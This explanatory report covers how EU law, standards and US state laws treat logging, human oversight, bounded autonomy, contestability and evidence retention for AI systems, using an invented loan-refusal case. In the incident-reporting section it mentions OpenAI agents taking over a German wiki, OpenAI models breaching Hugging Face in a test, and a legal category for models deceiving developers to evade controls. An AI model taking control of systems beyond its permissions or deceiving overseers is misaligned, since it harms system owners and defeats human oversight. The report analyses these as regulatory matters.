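# Traceability, Human Oversight, Bounded Autonomy, Contestability and Evidence Preservation in AI Regulation and Assurance

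## The five requirements and the kinds of rules that contain them

Traceability, human oversight, bounded autonomy, contestability and evidence preservation are five properties that legislators, standards bodies and auditors ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the organisations that run them. They appear in the European Union's AI Act, data protection law, technical standards and voluntary frameworks. These sources overlap a good deal in content but differ in legal force and often in precision. For instance, a statute may require a bank to have a person oversee its lending system without specifying how much time that person should have for each file.

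### What the five properties mean

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what an AI system did, which inputs and version it used, and who was involved. It usually relies on logs, which are time-stamped records of events that a system generates automatically as it runs. Evidence preservation means keeping logs, documents and system states intact so that somebody can examine an incident or a decision later. Traceability doesn't guarantee evidence preservation, because a system can log every step and then overwrite the file a week later.

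Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and intervene. It is meaningful when those people have the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. This is only a working definition. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the popular assurance that there is a "human in the loop", concludes that the legal meaning of effective oversight under the AI Act is not yet clear.

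Bounded autonomy means setting limits in advance on what an AI system may do without human approval. Examples include a spending cap and a list of databases that the system may read but not change. Legal texts often use other terms for it.

Contestability means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it, have it reconsidered and, if it is wrong, have it corrected. An explanation alone is not enough, because explaining a wrong decision does not correct it.

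### The loan case

This report uses one invented case as an example from here on. A woman applies to a lender for a consumer loan. The lender uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools and taking actions. The agent gathers her data, scores her and refuses the loan. Nine months later she complains.

### How the properties depend on one another

An appeal needs a record of the decision, and the person appealing must be able to see the relevant part of it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision record must preserve, points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was not recorded. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that without access to the relevant information, the European right to contest an automated decision may become meaningless, and questions whether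 an organisation that cannot supply that information should automate the decision.

More logging does not necessarily help. An agent may consult several sources and call several tools before it produces a result. Even with ample logs, a provider can be unable to tell which retrieval, tool call or model step determined the disputed decision, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

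An overseer needs a way to stop the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) locates this control at the tool call, the moment when an agent tries to query a database, send a message or start a transaction. If software checks every call before it runs, it can block a call that exceeds a preset limit or hold a call for a person's approval. If the agent instead received a broad credential at the start of the task, the overseer may only see actions after they have happened. Bounded autonomy and human oversight therefore tend to rely on the same software check. The review drew on 89 primary sources to assess whether agents' actions were traceable to a person, bounded by what that person had delegated, and contestable afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably achieved all three from end to end.

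A record cannot serve as reliable evidence once someone has deleted or altered it. Organisations often delete records innocently, because storage costs money and data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary. Alteration is harder to deal with. If an organisation cannot show that its log is the original, the other side in a dispute has little reason to accept it, even if it is accurate.

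*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) arranges most of these dependencies into one sequence. Someone with authority sets a limit, and engineers turn it into a policy that software can check at a point the system cannot bypass. A breach moves the system into a safe state. The operator then preserves the evidence and provides a remedy, and an independent party must authorise the restart. According to the paper, the design's effectiveness is untested, so the sequence is better read as a description of the dependencies than as evidence that the design works.

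An organisation that achieves one of these properties does not automatically achieve the next. A working override button does not produce the documents an auditor needs, and a log that an auditor can follow may be far too dense for someone who has to decide in real time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating AI agents, therefore measures oversight and evidence separately. For oversight, it measures whether reviewers override or escalate correctly and how often the system interrupts them. For evidence, it measures whether a reviewer can replay what happened and find support for each claim.

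### What force each kind of rule has

The same sentence about logging can be a legal duty in one document and a suggestion in another. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of seven countries and the EU, and warns against treating these kinds of documents as interchangeable. A statute can create a duty and leave later rules to set out how it works, while voluntary guidance may describe the practice in much more detail but carry no penalty for ignoring it.

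Statutes are legally binding. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and breaches can lead to fines. Its requirements are general, so it relies on harmonised standards for technical detail. European standards bodies write these at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

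Regulators' guidance has less legal force than legislation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies would still be unwise to ignore them. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) predicts that the guidelines will influence how authorities read the Act and what they choose to enforce. The Act also requires member states to take certain Commission guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

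Voluntary frameworks are not binding by themselves. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They can become binding, for example, when a government requires its suppliers to follow one or a customer writes one into a contract.

In certification, an outside body checks an organisation or product against a stated set of requirements and issues a certificate. The certificate's value depends on those requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management systems of organisations that develop or use AI. A lender certified against it has shown an auditor that it has policies, responsibilities and reviews in place. The certificate does not establish that any particular loan refusal was correct, and it does not create the AI Act's presumption of compliance.

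The Act has its own procedure for demonstrating that a system meets the legal requirements, the conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, only biometric systems among the Act's listed high-risk uses currently involve outside assessment bodies. A credit-scoring system can therefore reach the market without an independent assessment.

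### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between two roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. If the lender in the loan case bought its agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. But "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use, so a lender that built the agent itself has the duties of both roles.

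In a third case, probably a common one with agents, the lender turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer. The Act then treats the lender as the provider, and the original supplier must provide technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, releases the supplier from these duties if it had clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The lender could then be responsible for a system whose workings it has no right under this provision to inspect.

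Most of the duties at issue attach only to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, or be such a product itself, where the product legislation in Annex I of the Act requires a third-party assessment. Or it may serve one of the uses that Annex III lists under eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
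- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Credit scoring of individuals falls under essential services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that uses payment behaviour and income to rate a person's creditworthiness for a consumer credit decision. It excludes a system that only handles complaints after a credit decision, as long as that system does not score the person again. So if the lender used a second AI system to process the woman's complaint, the high-risk rules might not cover it, even though they cover the system that refused her.

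Providers can avoid the classification for some listed uses. The *High-risk AI systems* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, lists exceptions for narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, the detection of patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, and preparatory tasks. None applies to a system that profiles people. The Act adopts the data protection definition of profiling, which covers automated scoring of a person's finances, so the exceptions should not help the lender.

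Two other ways of avoiding high-risk classification also appear to fail, at least as the European Commission reads the Act in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting an agent into modules, such as one for data collection and another for scoring, does not work either, because the Commission assesses linked components as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. It expressly extends this approach to agentic AI. That clarification was needed because, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU enacted the AI Act before AI agents came into widespread use. They argue that the Act faces significant obstacles in governing them.

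### When the AI Act's duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the part most relevant here. The table combines the amended text with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
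| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules then applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
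| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I |

The delay is sixteen months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products. It covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but those sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems (including logging and human oversight) and the corresponding duties of providers and deployers.

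Missing standards were one reason for the postponement. Providers would have had to prove compliance without the main tool the Act offers for doing so. In the amendment's recitals, the legislators also cite late guidance and member states' delay in setting up supervisory authorities. The new dates are fixed and will not move if the standards are late again. This could happen, since most of the standards were still under development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note.

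If a system of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A lender that introduces its agent in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

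### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts and standards are the easiest evidence to collect, but they show only what somebody demands, and a reader can mistake a documented duty for actual practice. Prabhakar and colleagues avoid this mistake by scoring only what a country's policies provide on paper, without estimating enforcement or outcomes. A draft standard is even weaker evidence, because the final version may differ. Decisions by courts and regulators show what a provision meant in an actual dispute, though usually under laws older than the AI Act, whose high-risk rules do not yet apply.

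In an experiment, a researcher can plant errors in a system's recommendations and count how many a reviewer catches, which cannot be learned from reading a statute. However, participants know they are in a study and may be more attentive than a tired loan officer at the end of the week. They may also be less expert.

Field records, such as incident reports, usage data and audit findings, come closest to showing what happens in practice, but they cover only what somebody noticed, wrote down and released. An organisation may report few incidents simply because its logs are poor.

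## What the law requires to be recorded and preserved

The AI Act requires providers to keep documents about a system for ten years. After six months, however, they may be free to delete the logs, which record what the system did on a particular day. A borrower who was refused a loan would probably need the logs more than the documents. Financial law, liability law and data protection law also affect how long logs should be kept, but not all in the same direction.

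### What a high-risk system must log

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Because this is a design requirement, it falls on the provider. A system without a logging function does not comply, even if an employee records everything by hand.

*Article 12*, which the data protection training site RGPD reproduces, requires the logs to serve three purposes. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee. They must support post-market monitoring, which is the provider's ongoing check on how its product performs after release. They must also let the deployer monitor the system while it operates.

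The logging purposes in Article 12 all concern how the system behaves in general, and none refers to the person affected by a decision. A lender could log daily refusal rates, the distribution of scores and every error message, and detect drift in time, yet still be unable to show why its agent refused a particular applicant. Article 12 does not expressly require records detailed enough to reconstruct each decision, although an authority might argue that a single case can reveal a risk to fundamental rights.

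The Act is specific about one kind of system only. Remote biometric identification recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Article 12(3), which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces from the Official Journal, sets a minimum log for it:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

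This list covers the input data only for searches that produced a match, so an investigator can reconstruct a false match more easily than a missed one. The legislators wrote no comparable list for lending, which could have included the application data, the version of the scoring model and the name of the employee who approved the refusal.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, so that an authority can judge whether it complies. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the system's version, architecture and training data, its test reports, and an assessment of the human oversight it needs. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows smaller companies to provide these elements on a simplified form, which the Commission must create and outside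 assessors must accept.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep this file, along with its quality management documents and declaration of conformity, for ten years after it places the system on the market or puts it into service. An investigator can use the file to learn how the provider designed and tested the loan agent, but it contains nothing about any particular applicant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers in nearly identical terms. Both must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore still break the rule if the system's purpose called for keeping them longer. Breaching either duty can lead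 to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies.

The words "under its control" matter for agents because different companies may hold different parts of the record. If the software company hosts the loan agent, it may hold the detailed trace while the lender sees only a score and a refusal. If the agent runs on a third company's model, some of the prompts may exist only on that company's servers, and that company is neither provider nor deployer of the credit-scoring system. The amended Article 25 does require a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article does not mention logs, but a careful provider would use that contract to secure them.

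Financial institutions subject to EU financial services law on their internal arrangements must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. Banking rules may therefore require a bank to keep its logs for much longer than six months. A consumer lender outside those rules has to meet only the general six-month minimum.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 adds duties beyond ordinary logging when a serious incident occurs. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

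According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the member state where it occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. If time is short, the provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

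Under the 2026 amendment, a provider now generally reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, if the same company or group of companies developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office can also order a company under its supervision to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance, and its inspectors may copy or seal records. National authorities still mostly supervise systems provided by regulated financial institutions. A software company that trained the model behind its own loan agent could therefore face a retention order from the AI Office, while a bank that built the same agent would not.

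After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the Act's most direct rule on evidence preservation, but its scope is narrow. It binds the provider and does not mention the deployer. It requires only notice, so the provider may alter the system once it has informed the authorities. Because the rule covers investigations, a provider could also argue that it does not apply to a routine update or a scheduled log deletion.

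The same paragraph also requires corrective action. A provider that finds a dangerous fault has good reason to patch it immediately, but the patch may destroy the only running copy of the faulty version. The paragraph does not prevent the provider from copying the model, its configuration and the logs before notifying the authority and making the repair, but it does not expressly require this.

### The Commission's draft guidance

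The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on incident reporting. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date passed, apparently without a final version. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the 2026 amendment, describes the final guidance as unpublished, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed only the draft after the amendment.

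The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) addresses some of this criticism. It treats an incident as the cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, and it counts harm that comes about through a human decision. In one example, which closely resembles the loan case, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan on that basis.

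Under the draft, not every wrongful refusal by a lender is reportable. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, for instance when a credit scorer excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The Commission set this threshold because authorities could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that call for no action. But a lender then needs good records to know whether it must report. One refused woman is not a reportable incident, but four hundred women refused for the same bad reason probably are, and the difference can only be found by comparing cases. If the lender deletes its logs every six months, it may never detect a pattern that develops slowly.

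The draft also interprets the ban on alterations more broadly than the legal text alone suggests. Its test is whether a change affects components involved in the incident, the availability of data for the investigation, or the ability to reconstruct the sequence of events. Its examples include updating software, disabling monitoring tools, overwriting training data and modifying log files. On this interpretation, a scheduled deletion that removed the relevant logs after an incident could well require prior notice.

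The Act also requires deployers to inform the provider "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. A lender that bought its agent should therefore know how to contact the supplier at any time, including weekends.

The draft narrows the reporting duty for companies that already report incidents under other EU laws. Financial entities report major technology failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, so under the AI Act they would report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft's example is a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The narrower duty applies only if the provider itself has an equivalent duty under another law, so it may not cover an ordinary software company that sells credit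 scorers.

The document is unfinished. Several of its lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, and the Commission promised to explain some overlaps with other laws later. It is also partly out of date, because it includes machinery among the products subject to Article 73. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write corresponding rules that apply by 2 August 2028.

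### Whether Article 73 binds anyone yet

The amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting, while the site's *Article 12* page gives the postponed dates for logging. On paper, companies must already report incidents involving systems that they do not yet have to equip with logs.

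In practice, this duty seems to bind few companies, if any. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, but systems are classified as high-risk under Article 6, which is among the postponed provisions. The amended Article 111 also exempts older systems from the whole regulation, including Article 73, until their design changes significantly.

Article 73 most likely has no practical effect on credit scoring before 2 December 2027, although neither the amendment nor the Commission's page states this outright. The opposing argument is that the legislators chose exactly which sections to postpone and did not include Article 73, and that an authority could use Annex III to identify high-risk systems before Article 6 applies. This reading seems weaker because it would deprive the transitional rule of much of its effect.

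### Incident duties for developers of the most capable models

By contrast, Article 55 of the Act has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines are in the EU's voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which helps signatories demonstrate compliance.

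As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The US states of California and New York have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is aimed at large developers of similar models.

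| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New York State |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

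The EU deadlines depend on the type of harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm network act legal, lists the deadlines for signatories to the code as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A signatory must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, signatories should also keep their incident documentation for at least five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for ordinary logs.

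What triggers a report matters more than how soon it is due, although New York's deadline looks the strictest. California's SB 53 covers a narrow set of events. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could suffer a major theft without having to report it to California. Loss of control over a model is subject to the same condition. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls is a separate category, which counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

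After OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki, TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that the EU code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour without demonstrable harm, and that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. A laboratory's internal model may therefore fall outside the duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that another incident that summer, in which OpenAI models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) draws on the same breach to call for stronger information-sharing requirements.

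The American laws require less record-keeping than reporting. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. None of the three regimes requires a developer to keep records of ordinary conversations or ordinary loan refusals. They concern serious or catastrophic harm, so they would not help the woman in the loan case.

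### What records are worth in a liability claim

A regulator can fine a company for missing records, but in a civil claim, missing records usually hurt the claimant, who bears the burden of proof. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, shifts some of that burden. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

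Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court may also require the defendant to present it in an accessible and understandable form, which could matter for an agent's trace that may run to thousands of lines.

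Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage she suffered. A claimant might use this second ground against a provider that never built the logging function Article 12 requires, but she would have to convince the court that logging is such a requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

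A well-kept log is therefore also useful to a careful provider, because it may be the best means of rebuttal. But the directive is weak on preserving evidence. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a provider that lawfully deleted its logs two years earlier is not withholding evidence. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the defendant's identity, while the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. The ten-year file under Article 18 fits better, since claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

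The refused borrower probably could not use the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A refused loan is a purely economic loss, and under the directive's recitals neither that nor discrimination is enough on its own to create liability. The liable party is also usually the manufacturer, so a lender that only uses the agent is not an obvious defendant. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

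### The loan case, month by month

Suppose the software company first sells its agent in mid-December 2027, after the high-risk rules for credit scoring have begun to apply, and that it and the lender both choose the six-month minimum.

| Date | Event | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The agent refuses the loan | Logs of the run; technical documentation |
| 10 July 2028 | Both companies delete the logs | Technical documentation; any credit file kept under other rules |
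| 10 October 2028 | The woman complains | The same |

In October, an investigator can still learn how the agent was meant to work and how it performed in tests from the documentation, which should survive until December 2037. But the records of the run itself are gone, including the data the agent retrieved and any tool call that returned a wrong figure. If the agent confused her with someone of the same name, there may be no way to show it.

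The deletion met the six-month minimum and came three months before the complaint, but it may still have been unlawful. Articles 19 and 26(6) also require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which here is deciding who gets credit. If borrowers in her country ordinarily have a year to complain or three years to sue, a regulator could reasonably say that six months was too short. However, no official text ties the period to complaint or limitation deadlines, so the lender could answer that it chose the only figure the Act gives for keeping logs.

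Financial law offers the best chance of preserving the evidence. If the lender is a bank, its logs are part of its regulatory documentation and subject to the same retention period. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 also requires creditors to document and keep the information they used to assess creditworthiness. That might preserve the applicant's income and debt figures, and a wrong figure could decide her complaint. It would not necessarily preserve the order in which the agent called its tools, or the prompt containing its instructions for weighing the results.

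She could have saved the logs by acting earlier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives her a right to a copy of her personal data and lets her ask a company to keep data it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim. She could use these rights only while the data existed, so she would have had to realize within six months that there was something worth keeping, which many people who receive a short refusal letter would not.

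The remaining ways to preserve the records depend on luck. Under the Commission's draft reading, the incident rules might have stopped the deletion if the lender had discovered a discriminatory pattern by June. A retention order from the AI Office or a preservation order from a court would also have stopped it, if someone had requested one before July.

### What the text leaves open

Most of the uncertainty in these provisions comes from the word "appropriate". Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to that purpose. The Act provides no scale for judging either. The Commission must write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, and it has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on post-market monitoring plans. Because logs must support this monitoring,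 among other purposes, providers may learn what monitoring requires of them only three months before the rules apply to credit scoring.

It is equally unclear which events belong in the log. In one engineering reading, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* page recommends logging each inference (each time the model produces an output) so that engineers can find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour and detect drift. It also recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for the process that built the model, so that engineers can trace a fault back to the training data. This is sensible advice for a conventional credit scorer that turns one row of figures into one number.

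That scheme is harder to apply to an agent, which may read an instruction, query a credit bureau, misread the answer, query a second source and then decide. Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls or model versions. Arguably all of them count as events to be recorded, since without them the provider could not identify many of the situations in which the system presents a risk. The narrower view is that the Act requires only "events" to be recorded, and that the final score and any error messages are enough. The broader view seems more faithful to the stated purposes, at least for tool calls, because an agent that acts on a wrong answer from a database presents a risk that its output alone would not reveal.

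The technical documentation must identify the system's version, but a supplier may update the underlying model several times a year. Unless each log entry records the model version that produced it, an investigator may be unable to match the log to the documentation, even if both are complete. Adding a version number takes almost no effort, so there's little excuse for leaving it out.

Article 12 also does not address the integrity of logs. It does not require providers to make them tamper-evident, for example by attaching a cryptographic code to each entry that no longer matches if the entry is edited. The cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 address outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but offer less protection against a company that quietly edits its own records. Draft European standards on logging may settle some of these questions.

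A smaller gap concerns when the six months start. The natural reading is that the period runs from when the system generates each entry. If an agent works on an application for three weeks, the earliest entries would expire three weeks before the last, and an investigator could find a record of the refusal but not of the data retrieval that led to it. Counting from the final decision would avoid this.

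### Retention against data protection law

The hardest open question is how long logs may be kept. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs (data minimisation) and to keep the data only as long as it needs them (storage limitation). The 2026 amendment restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from some specific exceptions. The Act's log provisions also do not apply where data protection law "provides otherwise".

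One argument for deleting logs is that they can contain personal details. A loan agent's trace may include a salary, a list of purchases and a payment to a clinic. Prompts and retrieved documents can also include details that designers did not plan to collect. Every extra month of retention increases the chance that the data will leak or be put to a new use. Most applicants never complain, so long retention exposes all of them for the benefit of a few. The GDPR does not recognise a vague hope that data might be useful one day as a purpose for keeping it. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has recommended a general retention period of six months to a year for logs of who did what in a computer system. The AI Act's minimum of six months is at the bottom of that range.

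But deletion can also harm the person data protection law is meant to protect. A woman who cannot see how the lender used her data cannot correct it. The GDPR partly addresses this problem. Its right to erasure does not apply where somebody needs the data for a legal claim, and its accountability principle requires a company to be able to demonstrate its compliance. The lender also has an incentive to keep records only briefly, because it chooses the retention period and benefits if evidence of its mistakes is deleted before complaints arrive.

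Lawyers can also disagree about whether the GDPR may require logs to be kept for less than six months. One reading is that it can, because the log articles expressly defer to data protection law. The other is that the GDPR contains no retention periods and so does not "provide otherwise" about logs, while the AI Act creates a legal obligation that justifies keeping them. The second reading seems stronger for the six-month minimum, but it does not justify keeping logs longer, so a company that does so needs its own reasons.

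The company can supply those reasons without much difficulty if it separates its records. It could keep a compact file on each refusal (the inputs used, the model version, the tool results that mattered and the responsible employee) until the period for complaints or claims has ended. It could delete the raw trace much sooner, or replace names with codes and restrict access, although coded data generally remain personal data if the company can reverse the code. It could also keep records of approved applications for less time than records of refusals. This schedule satisfies storage limitation because each period has a stated purpose, and it would have preserved most of what the woman needed in October.

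Duties to delete personal data can still conflict with the need to preserve evidence. To test for discrimination, a provider may need data on ethnicity or health, which the amended Act allows it to use in exceptional cases. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, but it keeps a record of why it needed them. An applicant who later claims that the correction failed may therefore find an explanation of the test but not the data needed to repeat it.

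## What the law requires of human overseers

A lender may have two legal reasons for placing a loan officer between its AI agent and the applicant. First, the AI Act requires human oversight, so the provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must appoint suitable people to oversee it. Second, data protection law's special rules on automated decisions do not apply to a decision in which a person was genuinely involved.

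Except for biometric identification, the AI Act's oversight rules do not require a person to approve individual decisions. A lender could probably let its AI agent refuse loans without an officer seeing each refusal, provided someone competent monitors the system and can intervene. But data protection law would treat each refusal as automated, however closely someone monitored the system.

### What the provider must build

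Article 14 of the AI Act contains the main oversight duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In lending, a foreseeable misuse might be an officer under time pressure confirming a whole page of refusals at once.

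The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider of the loan agent might build in a screen that shows the main reasons for each score, and a hold on any refusal where two data sources disagree. It might also call for a second officer at the lender to recheck one refusal in twenty. The provider must describe these measures in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow.

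Article 14 allows a provider to use either kind of measure or both, but the system itself must still be open to effective oversight. Delivering a bare score with a long manual would therefore be risky, because instructions to the lender cannot make up for a design that nobody can understand.

The provider must also supply the system in a way that gives overseers certain abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Besides being able to stop the system, they must be able to:

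- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other information shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output

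Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but does not expressly require it to measure or reduce the bias. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether such warnings change what people do.

The ability to override depends heavily on small design choices. Suppose the officer can confirm a refusal with one click, but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to reverse it. He has the ability that Article 14 describes, but the software makes it much easier to agree than to disagree. A lender may have good reasons for this, since an unjustified loan can cost it money and harm the borrower. But an authority assessing whether people can "effectively" oversee the system would have reason to examine the whole procedure, not only whether an override button exists.

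### Whom the deployer must appoint

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act places these duties on the deployer and none on the overseer personally. If a lender's untrained officer misses an obvious error, the issue under the Act is the lender's decision to appoint him.

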